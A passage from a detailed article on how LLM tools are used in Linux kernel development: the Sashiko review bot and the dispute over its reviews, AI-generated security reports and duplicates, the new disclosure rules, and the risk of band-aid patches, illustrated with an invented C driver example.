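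More computing power can improve the trade-off. By August 2026 Jakub Kicinski, a maintainer of the networking code, had secured a budget for AI reviews through Meta. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reports that he was running several leading models on each patch to filter out invented problems. The idea is that two different models will seldom invent the same bug.

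How much this helps depends on the rule for combining the answers. Suppose two models each independently find 53% of the bugs. If the system reports only what both models find, most of the invented bugs disappear, but so do many real ones, and the detection rate falls to 28%. If it reports everything that either model finds, the rate rises to 78%, but the patch author gets the false comments of both. In practice the models would tend to find the same easy bugs, so the first figure would be higher and the second lower. A third option is for one model to check the other's findings against the code, much as Sashiko's later stages do with a single model. That keeps more of the real bugs than requiring both models to find them, but somebody has to pay for another long reading of the code.

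## The dispute over whether developers must answer AI reviews

The dispute began over a routine clean-up on 19 March 2026, two days after Gushchin announced Sashiko. Stoakes (2026), in *[PATCH v2 0/9] mm/huge_memory*, posted nine patches to simplify a function that handles huge pages, large blocks of memory that the kernel manages as single units. Andrew Morton, who ran the memory-management subsystem, replied that the AI review contained questions about the patches. He complained that he would merge a series and find a list of possible problems on Sashiko's website half a day later.

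Morton first proposed waiting 24 hours after an author posted a series, letting the author read the AI review and perhaps prepare a new version, and then waiting another 24 hours. Sashiko didn't send emails yet, so Morton often told authors about their reviews, which he called "being tiresome".

On 21 March Morton went much further. He would not take a series unless Sashiko had been able to apply it and its author had resolved or "convincingly refuted" every question Sashiko raised. A patch describes changes to a particular version of the code, so if Sashiko tries it on a different version, the lines may not match and there will be no review. Stoakes had just worked a 13-hour day revising three series, and Sashiko could not apply two of them, although they applied to the memory-management repository. One cause of failure is largely outside an author's control. Gushchin acknowledged that if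 Morton already had the first version of a series in his repository, Sashiko couldn't remove it before trying the second.

### The objections

Stoakes asked Morton, "for crying out loud", not to do this. He objected that Morton had turned the tool into a gatekeeper without asking the people who do most of the reviewing. In his reply to Gushchin's announcement, he had found the tool useful, though a lot noisier than Mason's prompts running on Claude, and he already consulted it when he reviewed other people's patches.

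He also said that a newcomer might revise a series again and again to satisfy comments the LLM had made up, until a reviewer told them to stop, and that Sashiko might contradict a human maintainer. A second run often produces new comments, so a series might never be finished. Some comments were so intricate that only an expert could tell whether they were relevant, which meant more work for maintainers even if the rule was aimed at authors.

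On 23 March Stoakes went through the comments he didn't intend to act on in Sashiko's review of the next version of his series. One was about whether other functions had the same bug, which he considered a suggestion for future work but Sashiko had listed as a high-priority regression. Another was about whether an error path could use a null pointer, in code that runs only when a bug has already made the kernel unstable. Answering these questions didn't improve the series, though neither was absurd.

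Morton replied that "Rule #1" is surely to avoid adding bugs, and that Sashiko finds bugs. He argued that even if only half of its reports were right, that was plenty to justify the time spent checking them. If the checking meant that the subsystem merged less code with fewer bugs, he thought that was a good tradeoff. He also asked for some patience because, like everyone else, he was still working out how to use the tool.

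Pedro Falcato, another memory-management developer, found the rule almost insulting because Morton now wanted to require an LLM review before he merged a patch, but didn't require a review from the human experts on that code. Morton answered that very little unreviewed code got into the official kernel.

Mike Rapoport then counted the memory-management commits that had neither a Reviewed-by tag, a line in which a reviewer vouches for the patch, nor the weaker Acked-by. They made up 40% of the subsystem's commits in Linux 6.15. After memory management gained sub-maintainers for its different parts, the share fell to 9% in Linux 6.17 and was 13% in 6.19. Stoakes used a stricter test and found that 229 of 1,358 patches since 6.15, or 17%, were neither written nor approved by a sub-maintainer. Both left out DAMON, a part of memory management that monitors how programs use memory, because including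 it would have made the figures worse.

So Morton was wrong about the amount of unreviewed code. Rapoport argued that if it was worth slowing down for an AI review, it was worth slowing down for a human one, which can also judge whether code will be hard to maintain. That is fair, but Morton could have used the same figures to argue that an AI review can add the most to a patch no expert has looked at, and that waiting for experts only helps if they have time. Stoakes said he had already cut his reviewing sharply for a couple of months because of burnout and his objections to the review policy.

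Gushchin, who also helps to maintain memory management, took a middle position. He thought it was reasonable to make patch authors address critical and high-severity concerns, but not everything an LLM raised. Stoakes similarly proposed that sub-maintainers decide, and that they consider only serious findings that they could confirm quickly. The two proposals were close to a compromise, but Morton did not take it up in the thread, and the discussion ended without a decision.

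### Counting reviews or counting comments

Morton reported a "really high hit rate" for Sashiko after searching for his own emails that mentioned it and reading the replies. He counted 22 cases in which the author agreed that the patch needed changes, two in which the author said it didn't, and one in which he couldn't tell. A few more authors said their patch was fine but other code needed changing, and 10 to 15 hadn't replied.

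The hit rate of about 60% that people quote from this dispute comes from Stoakes, who added ten of the unanswered emails to the 25 replies and got 22 out of 35, or 63%. Without the unanswered emails, the rate would be 22 out of 25, or 88%.

Stoakes's main objection was that both figures count reviews, not comments. Suppose Sashiko writes 100 reviews containing 300 comments, and 60 of the reviews have one correct comment each. The hit rate is 60%, but only 20% of the comments are correct. Under Morton's rule, developers would have to fix 60 problems and write 240 refutations.

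Stoakes's own experience of Sashiko was better than that. He thought about half of its individual comments had some validity, which is consistent with Morton's count. If a review has three comments, and each independently has a 50% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.5³, or 88%. The exact match with Morton's 22 out of 25 is luck, but the calculation shows that the two men may not have disagreed about Sashiko's accuracy.

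Morton and Stoakes disagreed about how much the AI reviews were worth. If it takes ten minutes to check a comment and half of the comments are right, finding each real problem takes 20 minutes. If only 20% are right, it takes 50 minutes. Morton could reasonably say that a bug in memory management is worth either amount of time. Stoakes could reply that a few tired people have to do the checking, and that a correct comment can be about something trivial.

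Morton's sample was also small and probably made the AI reviews look better than they were. It included only reviews he had written to somebody about, and developers have good reason to agree with the person who decides whether to take their patch.

LWN covered the dispute in *The role of LLMs in patch review*, and its readers took it up too. pbonzini (2026), in *Everyone insane or what?*, wrote that most developers he had talked to found the false positive rate acceptable. Sashiko had found six things worth changing in one of his own series. He recommended it as a second opinion for developers making complex changes, but didn't think maintainers should have to look at its reports yet.

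Another reader in that discussion cited the developers of Coverity, a commercial program that searches code for bugs. They had written that a false positive rate above 30% was definitely bad and that they aimed for less than 20%, because users who see too many false alarms start to ignore the true ones. By that standard, Stoakes's 50% is far too high. pbonzini thought a higher rate was acceptable for an LLM because it looks at code at a higher level. The other reader replied that a wrong report takes just as long to dismiss, whatever produced it.

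iabervon (2026), in *False positive identification rate*, suggested that a false positive could do worse than waste time if a developer believes the wrong comment and introduces a bug while "fixing" the code. If that happened often enough, Sashiko could find half of the bugs in new patches and still make the kernel worse. iabervon had no figures, and neither did a reader who used Sashiko and thought the worry overblown because he had yet to see it persist in reporting a bug that wasn't there.

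### Somebody else's bug, and the idea of burden

This dispute led Brian Exelbierd to analyze the memory-management reviews, but he sorted the comments only by subject, so his analysis doesn't show how many were right. He had an LLM write the sorting program, but the program itself uses about 50 fixed text patterns, so it gives the same result every time.

*What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* offers evidence for both sides. Most of the comments were about the submitted patch, as Morton's rule assumed. But one review in five also mentioned older bugs, which added about 19 lines on average, and Morton's rule would have required developers to answer for code they hadn't written. Exelbierd thought this was more a social question than a statistical one, because once developers learn about a bug from a review, people may expect them to act on it.

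He then wanted to find out whether an LLM produces more false positives than human reviewers, but had trouble defining a false positive. His first definition was any substantial comment that leads to no change in the code. But a question can be useful even if the code doesn't change, so he tried measuring burden instead, counting every comment by a person or a machine that somebody had to read and that changed nothing.

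When two people argue about a patch and then leave it unchanged, at least one of them has usually learned something, and neither would call the conversation a waste. An LLM doesn't learn from the exchange, so the patch's author does the same work for much less benefit. Counting the comments that led to no code change therefore can't distinguish useful discussions from burdensome ones.

Exelbierd eventually suggested that kernel developers should be allowed to dismiss an AI comment on instinct, without proving it wrong. They could record what they dismissed to check later whether their instincts had blind spots, though he feared that others would use such records against them. Stoakes had asked Gushchin for something simpler, a tick and a cross next to each comment on the website. Gushchin was open to it because he needed the feedback. Marking a comment would take an author a few seconds once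 they had made up their mind, and would produce the data that everyone in the March dispute lacked.

### A bot's Reviewed-by tag

By May, Sashiko was emailing reviews to the subsystems that had asked for them. On 15 May it sent a Reviewed-by tag for a patch in which it had found no problems, and the next day Kozlowski demanded that it stop "faking tags". Under the kernel's documentation, the tag is a statement of opinion that the reviewer makes in the first person. Kozlowski argued that a tool has no opinions and is no more a reviewer than a dog or a hammer is.

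Guenter Roeck, who maintains the kernel's hardware-monitoring code, wanted an explicit rule against it. He had come to trust Sashiko's reviews significantly more than human ones, and had seen it find real bugs in patches that already had Reviewed-by tags from people. Jonathan Corbet, who wrote the text that Kozlowski quoted, said nobody was thinking of automated reviewers at the time. He certainly had humans in mind, and he thought including bots was a stretch.

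Konstantin Ryabitsev also raised a practical objection. He pointed out that people who add such a tag take on a binding responsibility for the change, and that many tools send later questions about the code to their addresses, but a bot can't answer those questions. Gushchin paused the tags the same day. He had only wanted to save maintainers from having to visit the website, and he accepted a suggestion from Greg KH, another senior maintainer, to use an ordinary sentence that other tools wouldn't pick up.

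Jani Nikula, who works on graphics drivers at Intel, made perhaps the best argument against the tag. A maintainer can check a bug report from an LLM, even if doing so is laborious, but has nothing to check when a review finds no problems. The value of such a review depends on which model ran and how much computing it used. People earn trust as reviewers over years, but the model behind the name "Sashiko" can change while the name stays the same.

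Some developers proposed a separate tag, such as "Scanned-by", to record that an AI had checked a patch. Kozlowski saw no reason to keep this in the kernel's history, which doesn't record when other checking tools find nothing. Mauro Carvalho Chehab, another maintainer, preferred to mention Sashiko only when its report led to a change, as authors do with human reviewers.

Some of Kozlowski's irritation came from how the review emails were set up. A colleague had added his address to the recipients for the device-tree subsystem, which deals with descriptions of hardware, and Gushchin removed it. A patch sent to several mailing lists also got the combined email settings of all of them, so people could receive reviews that their own subsystem hadn't asked for.

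### Ts'o and Intel's test bot

Theodore Ts'o compared Sashiko to Intel's zero-day bot, which tests kernel patches and reports regressions. The bot was closed source and copied its reports to LKML. Hardly anyone complained, apart from some grumbling in the bar at a conference, because the reports were useful and Intel paid for the hardware. Ts'o wanted to treat Sashiko the same way and let each subsystem decide.

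Laurent Pinchart, a media and graphics developer, replied that the two were opposites, since Intel's bot was a closed program that ran open-source tools, while Sashiko is an open program that relies on a closed model. He thought Coverity was a closer match. How developers check the reports matters more for the workload. If a bot reports that a patch breaks the build, the author can run the compiler and see the error, but somebody has to follow an LLM's argument about the code to find out if it is true.

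Ts'o's comparison still fits ext4, where the developers had checked the reviews. At a weekly video call, they agreed that the reviews were quite good and had found problems that people very familiar with the code had missed. They also complained that some comments were about old bugs, and that one was about a race, a bug that depends on timing, in code that only guesses which data a program will read next, where a wrong guess hardly matters. They found Sashiko better at finding problems than at suggesting fixes. They decided that these shortcomings were acceptable.

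### Repeated rounds, long emails and beginners

David Hildenbrand, a memory-management sub-maintainer, was particularly annoyed when the review of a revised series "suddenly includes new slop". An author who has dealt with every comment on version 2 expects version 3 to be nearly done. Gushchin planned to give Sashiko access to earlier versions and the discussion, so that its reviews could take the author's explanations into account. That should stop it from repeating points the author has already refuted. It won't prevent new comments on version 3, but if a new comment is correct, the author is better off getting it late than not at all.

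Chehab complained that Sashiko's reviews were too long. It had sent nine replies to a series of 13 patches and had tried to explain to him why he had made his own changes. As a maintainer, he wanted one short email per series, with security problems first. He would find an LLM valuable even if it was only 20–30% as accurate as a human reviewer, as long as it was good at catching security holes.

Authors could avoid many of these emails by running Sashiko themselves before posting, as Morton had hoped in March, but a review takes a lot of computing. Gushchin said an average review used 3.5 million tokens, and that he got around a hundred tokens a second when he tried open models on his laptop. At that speed, one review would take almost ten hours.

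Pinchart was more concerned about the effect on people. Inexperienced reviewers also miss things and add noise, but he thought maintainers should put up with this because those who stay get better, and the kernel needs more skilled reviewers. Sashiko doesn't learn from a maintainer's reply the way a beginner does. Kozlowski agreed, and added that getting credit for reviews helps newcomers grow in the community. If maintainers use up their patience on a bot, or if the bot has already found everything a beginner could have found, newcomers will have fewer ways to start.

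A beginner can also learn from an AI review. calvinowens (2026), in *Neat*, found that having to reject Sashiko's false positives was often productive, although he had let some of its solutions confuse him. He acknowledged that somebody under time pressure might feel differently. An author who doesn't know the code well enough to reject a wrong comment will probably do what it recommends. Danilo Krummrich, who had asked for Sashiko on the driver-core list, therefore wanted emails sent only to the author to include a request to discuss the findings on the list before acting on them.

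### What the subsystems ask for

Sashiko's emails remained a matter for each subsystem. Maintainers and developers described these arrangements between March and July 2026:

| Subsystem | Arrangement | Date |
|---|---|---|
| BPF | Starovoitov asked for reviews to go to the author and the BPF list | March |
| Hardware monitoring, watchdog | Roeck wanted reviews to go to the author and the list | May |
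| ext4 | Author and maintainer at first, then also the ext4 list | May |
| Graphics (parts of it) | AI reviews in use, but two people must be involved in every patch | May |
| DAMON | Author and the DAMON list | July |
| Memory management | Morton read the website and passed on questions | July |

None of these arrangements required a clean AI review before a patch could be accepted. Pinchart strongly opposed forcing authors to act on automated reviews, because he considered the use of closed models an ethical decision that each developer should make personally. Nikula expected the graphics developers' two-person rule to stay in place whatever they decided about AI.

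DAMON shows how informal the practice was. In April its maintainer, SeongJae Park, encouraged authors to share their Sashiko reviews on the list with a one-line opinion at the top, such as that Sashiko had found an issue and a new version would follow. Park soon forgot the guideline himself and apologised for the noise. By 28 July Sashiko was sending the reviews itself, and Park (2026), in *[RFC PATCH v1.1 09/10] Docs/mm/damon/maintainer-profile*, proposed deleting the old instructions as confusing.

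Morton, who had proposed the rule in memory management, announced on 21 April that he intended to begin stepping away from maintaining the subsystem, as LWN reported in *A new era for memory-management maintainership* (2026). By 1 June, Hildenbrand and Stoakes were discussing how the sub-maintainers could each run their own repository. This arrangement would leave the sub-maintainers to decide how to handle AI comments, which Stoakes had requested in March.

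Morton was less strict with patches that summer than he had threatened to be. On 30 June he put a series into mm-new, his repository for early testing, although Sashiko had found "a lot to talk about". He didn't think it was the final version but wanted to start testing it. On 4 July he passed on a batch of findings about another series and existing code, said the one he had checked looked real, and asked the people who knew the code to look at them.

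At the end of the month, Stoakes sent Morton a fix for a bug from 2018. Morton added it to mm-new and noted that human review was still pending. He also linked to Sashiko's comments and asked whether he should be worried about them.

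## Bug reports produced with AI

Sashiko reviews newly posted patches, so the author is usually around to answer. Reports about code already in the kernel often come from strangers. Anyone who thinks they have found a security hole can write to the kernel security team's private mailing list, where a small group of security officers checks the report, finds the responsible maintainers and helps them with a fix. The officers can't safely ignore a badly written report, because it might still be about a real hole.

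### A false report from 2025

On 19 July 2025 a researcher sent the kernel security team 11 claimed vulnerabilities in eBPF, the current form of the BPF subsystem. The researcher also sent them to linux-distros, a private list for the companies and projects that package Linux, although both lists ask reporters to wait until the kernel team has dealt with an issue before sending it to linux-distros. On 3 August the developer known as Solar Designer, who moderates the public security list oss-security, published the claims there (Solar Designer, 2025, in *Linux kernel*). In late September he asked whether anyone had fixed them. Willy Tarreau, who works with the kernel security team, asked the maintainers and reported on 24 September that they had not written a fix because none of the problems was a security issue (Tarreau, 2025, in *Linux kernel*).

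That took 67 days. Nobody recorded the hours of work involved, and most of the time was surely spent waiting. But for more than seven weeks of that time, readers of oss-security had reason to think the kernel had 11 unfixed vulnerabilities, four of them labelled critical.

The report appeared to be based on a lot of testing. It listed working exploits with success rates from 52% to 95%, a range of affected kernel versions and four processor families. Several of the claims concerned the verifier, the part of eBPF that checks a user's program before the kernel runs it. To refute a claim that a program can get past the verifier, a maintainer has to work out what the verifier accepts and why, and the verifier's code is some of the hardest in the kernel to reason about.

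After the verdict, Solar Designer reread the report and inferred from its inconsistent severity scores that an LLM had probably written at least part of it. The report scored each flaw on CVSS, a standard severity scale that runs up to 10. It defined critical as 8.5 or higher, yet it listed flaws with scores of 7.5 and 8.2 as critical, and put a flaw with a score of 6.8 in a group that started at 7.0. Solar Designer had noticed these errors in the summer and attributed them to sloppiness. In hindsight, he thought a person that careless with the scores would not have been so exact about everything else.

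He also tried a statistical test. All 11 scores were different, although there were only 21 possible values between the lowest and the highest. If the scores were random, the chance of that would be about 4%, which he rightly considered too weak to prove anything. He had no quick way to detect such reports and expected the signs he did have to become less reliable. He could have asked the reporter how the scores were worked out, but thought they would end up discussing and correcting the scores of flaws that might not exist.

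### When the reports became useful

Greg Kroah-Hartman maintains the stable kernels, the versions most people run, and has been on the kernel security team since its creation in 2005. He complained on social media of getting several false reports a week from AI tools that couldn't parse C, sent by people who hadn't tested whether their proposed changes did anything. In a post quoted in LWN's *Quote of the week* (2025), he put the rate of hallucinated security reports at about one a week. He mentioned one good report from an AI tool, sent with a patch by people who had first checked that the bug was real.

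Greg KH was still wary at the end of the year. When somebody asked about three bug reports on 20 December, he replied that they looked AI-generated and "could be a lie" (*A couple of security issues?*, 2025).

By March 2026 Greg Kroah-Hartman had changed his mind. "Something happened a month ago, and the world switched," he said in an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *Linux Maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman Says AI Tools Now Useful, Finding Real Bugs* (2026). "Now we have real reports." That puts the change in about February. He said the security teams of other large open-source projects were seeing the same thing. He didn't know the cause, but guessed that the tools had passed some inflection point.

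Other developers noticed the improvement earlier. A developer of systemd, the program that starts and manages services on most Linux systems, said the quality of the project's bug reports had "skyrocketed" late in 2025. The comment came in a discussion started by hanno (2026), who admits to a bias towards stories of AI failing. According to Brockmeier, Torvalds told the Minneapolis audience on 20 May that things had changed about half a year before. The tools probably improved steadily, with each project noticing when good reports began to outnumber bad ones.

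Willison (2026) quotes Tarreau as saying that the security list received two or three reports a week around 2024 and about ten a week over the following year, with the whole increase due to AI slop. From the beginning of 2026 it received 5 to 10 a day, most of them correct. That is 35 to 70 a week if weekends are like other days. Tarreau's figures for 2025 imply seven or eight bad AI reports a week, far more than the one a week in Kroah-Hartman's post. The two may have described different months, or Kroah-Hartman may have counted only reports that were entirely made up.

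Better reports also meant more work. Maintainers only have to check a false report, but when a report is true, somebody also has to write a fix, review it and get it into the older kernels that people still use. Tarreau said the team had to bring in more maintainers to help.

A report can also describe a real bug but be wrong about its importance. The systemd developer said LLMs often report real bugs as security issues because they don't understand a program's security model, meaning what it is supposed to protect and from whom. A kernel developer, brauner, had earlier complained about reports that presented normal system behaviour as vulnerabilities. For example, an LLM might find that the kernel crashes when someone mounts a deliberately corrupted disk image. The crash is worth fixing, but it is usually an ordinary bug, because the kernel's security model relies on an administrator controlling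 what gets mounted. As hanno pointed out, people also have trouble telling ordinary bugs from security issues.

### Kroah-Hartman's own testing

Kroah-Hartman also tried the tools himself. He said one "really stupid prompt" had turned up 60 problems, with a fix for each. By his account, about two-thirds of the fixes were right but needed cleanup and better explanations. The rest were wrong but still pointed to what he called "a relatively real problem".

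In April 2026 other developers noticed a branch named "clanker", a mocking word for a robot, in his copy of the kernel. It's FOSS's *Is a Clanker Being Used to Carry Out AI Fuzzing* describes the branch as the output of an AI-assisted fuzzer, a tool like syzkaller. He started with the code for SMB, a network file-sharing protocol, because he could easily test it with virtual machines on his own computer.

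The tool flagged three possible problems that an untrusted client might cause. The kernel didn't properly check a length supplied by the client. It read the third entry of a list without checking that the list had three entries. It also failed to free some memory if it couldn't decode part of a login message. Kroah-Hartman posted a patch for each problem and told the reviewers not to trust the patches and to "verify that I'm not just making this all up".

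A reviewer can check these claims far more easily than the eBPF ones. The reviewer only has to find out whether an earlier line guarantees that the list has three entries, and the patch shows where to look. The reviewers also knew that Kroah-Hartman had sent the patches and could ask him how he had tested them. He had already turned a suspicion into something they could confirm or reject, whereas the 2025 reporter left that work to the maintainers.

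It's FOSS supposed that the tool only found the bugs and that Kroah-Hartman wrote the fixes, but this may oversimplify what happened. The LLM had written fixes in his earlier experiment, and *Linux in the Land of LLMs* (Kroah-Hartman, 2026), his slides for a keynote in London on 25 June, recommends using LLMs to fix problems too.

Greg Kroah-Hartman runs the LLM on a small desktop computer that he named gkh_clanker_t1000, without a cloud service. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel's second-in-command uses Framework Desktop to hunt bugs with local AI* reports that by the time he posted a photograph of the computer, maintainers had accepted nearly two dozen patches made with the LLM's help since 7 April. The patches fixed bugs in sound, input devices and several other parts of the kernel.

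Kroah-Hartman was still rude about the tools in *LLMs and the kernel security process* (2026), his slides for a talk in Korea in August. He called LLMs dumb, eager to please and far too talkative, and put the error rate of even the best models at a quarter. He also described a test in which someone he did not name ran an LLM on 200 targets for three days, at a cost of $10,000, and got 108 verified critical findings. That is about $93 per finding, not counting the time people spent verifying them. The low price helps explain why so many people send reports.

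### Mythos and the rise in security fixes

Anthropic's Mythos model appeared in April 2026, and the number of security fixes in the kernel rose steeply that year. Releases in the 6.x series had fixed an average of about 500 CVEs each, according to it-daily's *Linux Kernel Approaches 2,000 Reported Vulnerabilities per Version* (2026), which cites a slide by Kroah-Hartman. Linux 7.0 fixed more than 1,000 and 7.2 fixed 1,500. On 1 September the figure was approaching 2,000.

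Mythos can't have started this. Linux 7.0 also came out in April, after about two months of preparation, so developers must have written most of its fixes before the model was available. Kroah-Hartman had also reported the change in March. Mythos may well have contributed to the later increase, but the slide counts fixes per release, regardless of how the bugs were found. TechSpot (2026) attributes the rise to AI systems in general and singles out GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that helped find over 1,000 critical vulnerabilities in the kernel and other open-source projects.

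CVE counts are also a poor measure of danger. Kroah-Hartman once told a commenter that the kernel project assigned 13 CVEs a day and that anyone who fixed a kernel bug could easily get one. A doubling of the count therefore means that developers fixed many more bugs that might affect security, most of which may not have been serious.

Tarreau suspected that people were now reporting bugs faster than developers were writing them, and hoped that they were clearing an old backlog. Replying in *Significant raise of reports*, rgmoore (2026) agreed but argued that the backlog would clear only if new code got the same scrutiny before it was merged, as Andrew Morton wanted to do with Sashiko. Five months later the number of fixes was still rising. The count alone doesn't show whether this was due to a very large backlog, better tools or more new bugs.

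AI-produced bug reports hit networking hardest, according to the summary of Kroah-Hartman's July keynote at a conference for network developers. LWN's *Kernel code removals driven by LLM-created security reports* describes how some developers responded by proposing to delete old code so that nobody had to handle reports about it. The candidates included drivers for obsolete network cards, the ISDN telephone-line code and the amateur radio protocols. The developer who proposed removing the radio code wrote that it had long attracted bugs and that nobody had volunteered to help with them. Deleting the code gets rid of its bugs but also takes it away from anybody who still uses it.

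### Duplicates on the private list

Tarreau also mentioned in the spring of 2026 that the security list was now getting duplicate bug reports from different people every day, which had never happened before. Greg KH (2026) wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* on 30 April that different groups were reporting the same kernel bug within the few days it took to merge a fix. Clemens Lang had just described similar duplicates on oss-security.

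A private list makes this worse because people can't search earlier reports before they write, as they could on a public list. An officer has to recognise that two long, differently worded emails are about the same bug, and then tell the second reporter that somebody is already working on it or has fixed it.

Torvalds raised the problem on 17 May, when he released the fourth test version of Linux 7.1. He wrote that the flood of AI reports had made the security list "almost entirely unmanageable", with enormous duplication (GamingOnLinux, *Linux head says AI tools are great*, 2026). He also called handling such bugs privately "a waste of time for everybody involved" (Tom's Hardware, *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*), then pointed to new documentation.

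Tarreau proposed rules for AI-assisted reports on 26 April, and Kroah-Hartman (2026, *Documentation*) approved them the next day. On 9 May, Tarreau (2026, *Documentation*) posted a revised series, in which he also explained which bugs count as security bugs and told experienced reporters that they no longer needed to copy the security team on every message to a large group of maintainers.

The resulting text, the Linux kernel's *Security bugs*, requires anyone who "resorted to AI assistance to identify a bug" to "treat it as public". The reason given is that such bugs "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day". Reporters should still withhold the reproducer, the program or steps that trigger the bug, because publishing it "could cause unintended harm". They should mention that they have one and send it privately if a maintainer asks. The same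 applies to working exploits.

The change was smaller than it sounds. The Linux kernel's earlier guidance already let reporters use a public list for bugs that anyone could find with a common scanning tool, and Tarreau added AI tools to that exception. But he also made the demands on AI-assisted reports much stricter:

| | Bug found without AI | Bug found with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Where to report it | Privately to the maintainers, unless it is already public or trivial to find | Publicly |
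| Reproducer | Required in the report | Required, but sent only on request |
| Proposed fix | "Highly desirable" | The reporter should get one from the tool and test it |
| Style | Plain text | Plain text, short, with the main facts first and no speculation about the impact |

Tarreau also advised people to report a bug privately if they are unsure whether it is a security issue, which creates some tension in the text. Someone who has used an LLM to find what might be a serious security hole could follow either instruction.

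### Whether publishing helps attackers

A public report tells attackers about a hole before there is a fix. Holding back the reproducer gives less protection than it used to, because AI tools can often write one, as Tarreau himself noted. An attacker could ask an LLM to write it from the public description. Publication also gives users less time to prepare. The security team can delay the release of a fix for a secret bug by up to seven days, or exceptionally 14, so that companies can test and install it, but it releases fixes for public bugs immediately.

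The argument for the rule is that attackers have the same tools as the people reporting bugs. As an invented example, say each group running an LLM on the kernel has a 10% chance of finding a particular bug. If 20 groups besides the reporter's are looking, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. A duplicate report shows that someone else has found the bug. Attackers don't report the bugs they find, so the duplicates on the list can only understate how many people know about a bug.

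Treating every bug found with AI as public wrongly assumes that all of them are equally easy to find. Many people will find the easy bugs, but perhaps only one will find a bug that took a skilled researcher two weeks of work with an LLM. Tarreau's list received 5 to 10 reports a day. If one of those repeated another, the 60–80% outside that pair had no known duplicate. Treating them all as public is right for the easy bugs but probably wrong for a few of the hard ones, which may also be the most dangerous. The reporter usually can't tell which kind they have found.

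Posting on social media as gregkh, Kroah-Hartman argued that every early-disclosure list leaks, since governments would be unlikely to allow such lists otherwise, and that a list for software as widespread as the kernel would have to include the whole world. His slides put the mean time to exploit at 63 days in 2018, five days in 2024 and minus seven days in 2026. The negative figure presumably means that attackers were using holes, on average, a week before the fix or the announcement. If it is even roughly right for the kernel, attackers often already know about the holes that secrecy is meant to hide from them.

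He gave another reason in London. Others will see bugs found with an online LLM, he said, so people should run open models on their own machines to keep everything private. This doesn't fit the rule very well, because a local model keeps the report from the company that runs the LLM, but somebody else with the same model can still find the bug. Tarreau's text also makes no exception for local models.

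Publicising an exploit without warning is still unacceptable. In Minneapolis, three days after the release, Torvalds complained that kernel developers had twice recently learned of a serious hole at the same time as everybody else, and he asked security companies not to publicise holes this way for press attention. A plain report to the public list gives attackers a hint, but it also reaches the people who can write the fix. Tarreau argued that more readers also produce better fixes, because a small private group is more likely to overlook a legitimate use of the code and has less opportunity to test.

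### The demand for a patch and a person

In Mumbai, Torvalds asked for a suggested patch and a reporter who stays in the discussion, both of which the documentation already called for. How well this works depends on whether the reporter tests the patch. The people Kroah-Hartman complained about had sent proposed changes with their false reports. An LLM that has invented a bug can just as easily invent a fix, which may look sensible because an unnecessary check rarely does any visible harm.

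Testing makes it much harder to report a nonexistent bug by accident. The reporter has to trigger the bug on an unmodified kernel, apply the patch, and show that the same steps no longer trigger it. If the bug doesn't exist, an honest reporter will fail at the first step and not send the report. Tarreau wrote that if the reproducer doesn't work, or the tool can't produce one, the reporter should seriously question whether the report is valid. A dishonest reporter can still claim to have run the tests, as with the success rates given in the eBPF report, but a maintainer can now ask for the reproducer and run it.

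Maintainers may drop a report if its author doesn't answer promptly or can't explain the findings. This requirement to stay in the discussion mostly deters people who send a report and disappear, and is less useful against someone who pastes each question into an LLM and sends back the answer. Such a conversation can waste more time than the original report, as Solar Designer feared.

Tarreau justified the request for a patch by writing, "Many AI tools are actually better at writing code than evaluating it." This is nearly the opposite of the view Developpez attributed to Torvalds, but Tarreau was reading reports that exaggerated the consequences of a bug, while Torvalds was complaining about patches that hid the symptom. A shallow patch can still be useful to the security team because it shows which line the reporter believes is wrong, and Tarreau wrote that a tested fix saves maintainers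 time even if they choose another one.

Someone who can't program can report that their computer freezes whenever they run a certain command without supplying a fix, and the security team will help find the cause. But someone who used an LLM to investigate the same freeze is expected to include a tested patch and risks being ignored without one. This gives them a reason not to mention the LLM, and Solar Designer wrote that undisclosed AI use wastes the readers' time.

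Reporters without the right hardware are in a worse position. Tarreau wrote that if nobody can test a fix because the hardware is rare, the bug is probably not a security issue. That is sensible for a network card from 1995, but less so for expensive industrial equipment that many people depend on even though few own it. In August, gregkh (2026) announced a stricter rule for drivers/staging, the part of the kernel for drivers that aren't yet up to standard. He would accept no LLM-assisted patches there except security fixes that the sender had tested on the actual device.

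## Kernel patches written with AI

A band-aid patch is easy to write and hard to recognise, even in a few lines of C. In this invented example, a sensor driver polls its device in a background task and counts the readings in a buffer. When a program closes the device, the driver frees the buffer.

```c
static void sensor_poll(struct work_struct *work)
{
        struct sensor *s = container_of(work, struct sensor, poll_work);

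        s->buf->samples++;              /* crashes if buf is NULL */
}

static void sensor_close(struct sensor *s)
{
        kfree(s->buf);
        s->buf = NULL;
}
```

If a poll is still waiting to run when the program closes the device, `sensor_poll` finds no buffer and crashes. The crash report names `sensor_poll`, so the obvious patch adds a check there:

```c
        if (!s->buf)
                return;
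        s->buf->samples++;
```

The patch stops the reported crash, but another processor can run `sensor_close` between the check and the last line. The poll may then write to memory that the kernel has already given to something else. This happens less often than the original crash, but it is worse because it can corrupt data without any visible sign.

The real mistake is that the driver frees the buffer while a poll may still need it. The repair is one line in the other function:

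```c
static void sensor_close(struct sensor *s)
{
        cancel_work_sync(&s->poll_work);        /* stop polling first */
        kfree(s->buf);
        s->buf = NULL;
}
```

The new line cancels any waiting poll and waits for a running one to finish. If an interrupt handler can schedule another poll afterwards, the driver has to disable the interrupt first. If `sensor_close` holds a lock that `sensor_poll` also needs, the two will wait for each other forever. A reviewer has to read the rest of the driver to rule out either problem.

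Testing doesn't easily distinguish the band-aid from the repair. If one close in a million falls into the gap after the check, a test that closes the device 1,000 times will pass 99.9% of the time with the band-aid. But if a million machines each close the device once a day, the bug will occur about once a day.

### What a passing patch proves

Research on using AI to repair the kernel has the same problem. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how kernel bugs get from discovery to a deployed fix, notes that automatic repair of ordinary programs relies on a large set of tests that define correct behaviour. A tool can easily generate many patches and keep the ones that pass. The kernel has no such tests, and a wrong patch may freeze the machine or silently corrupt data without failing any test.

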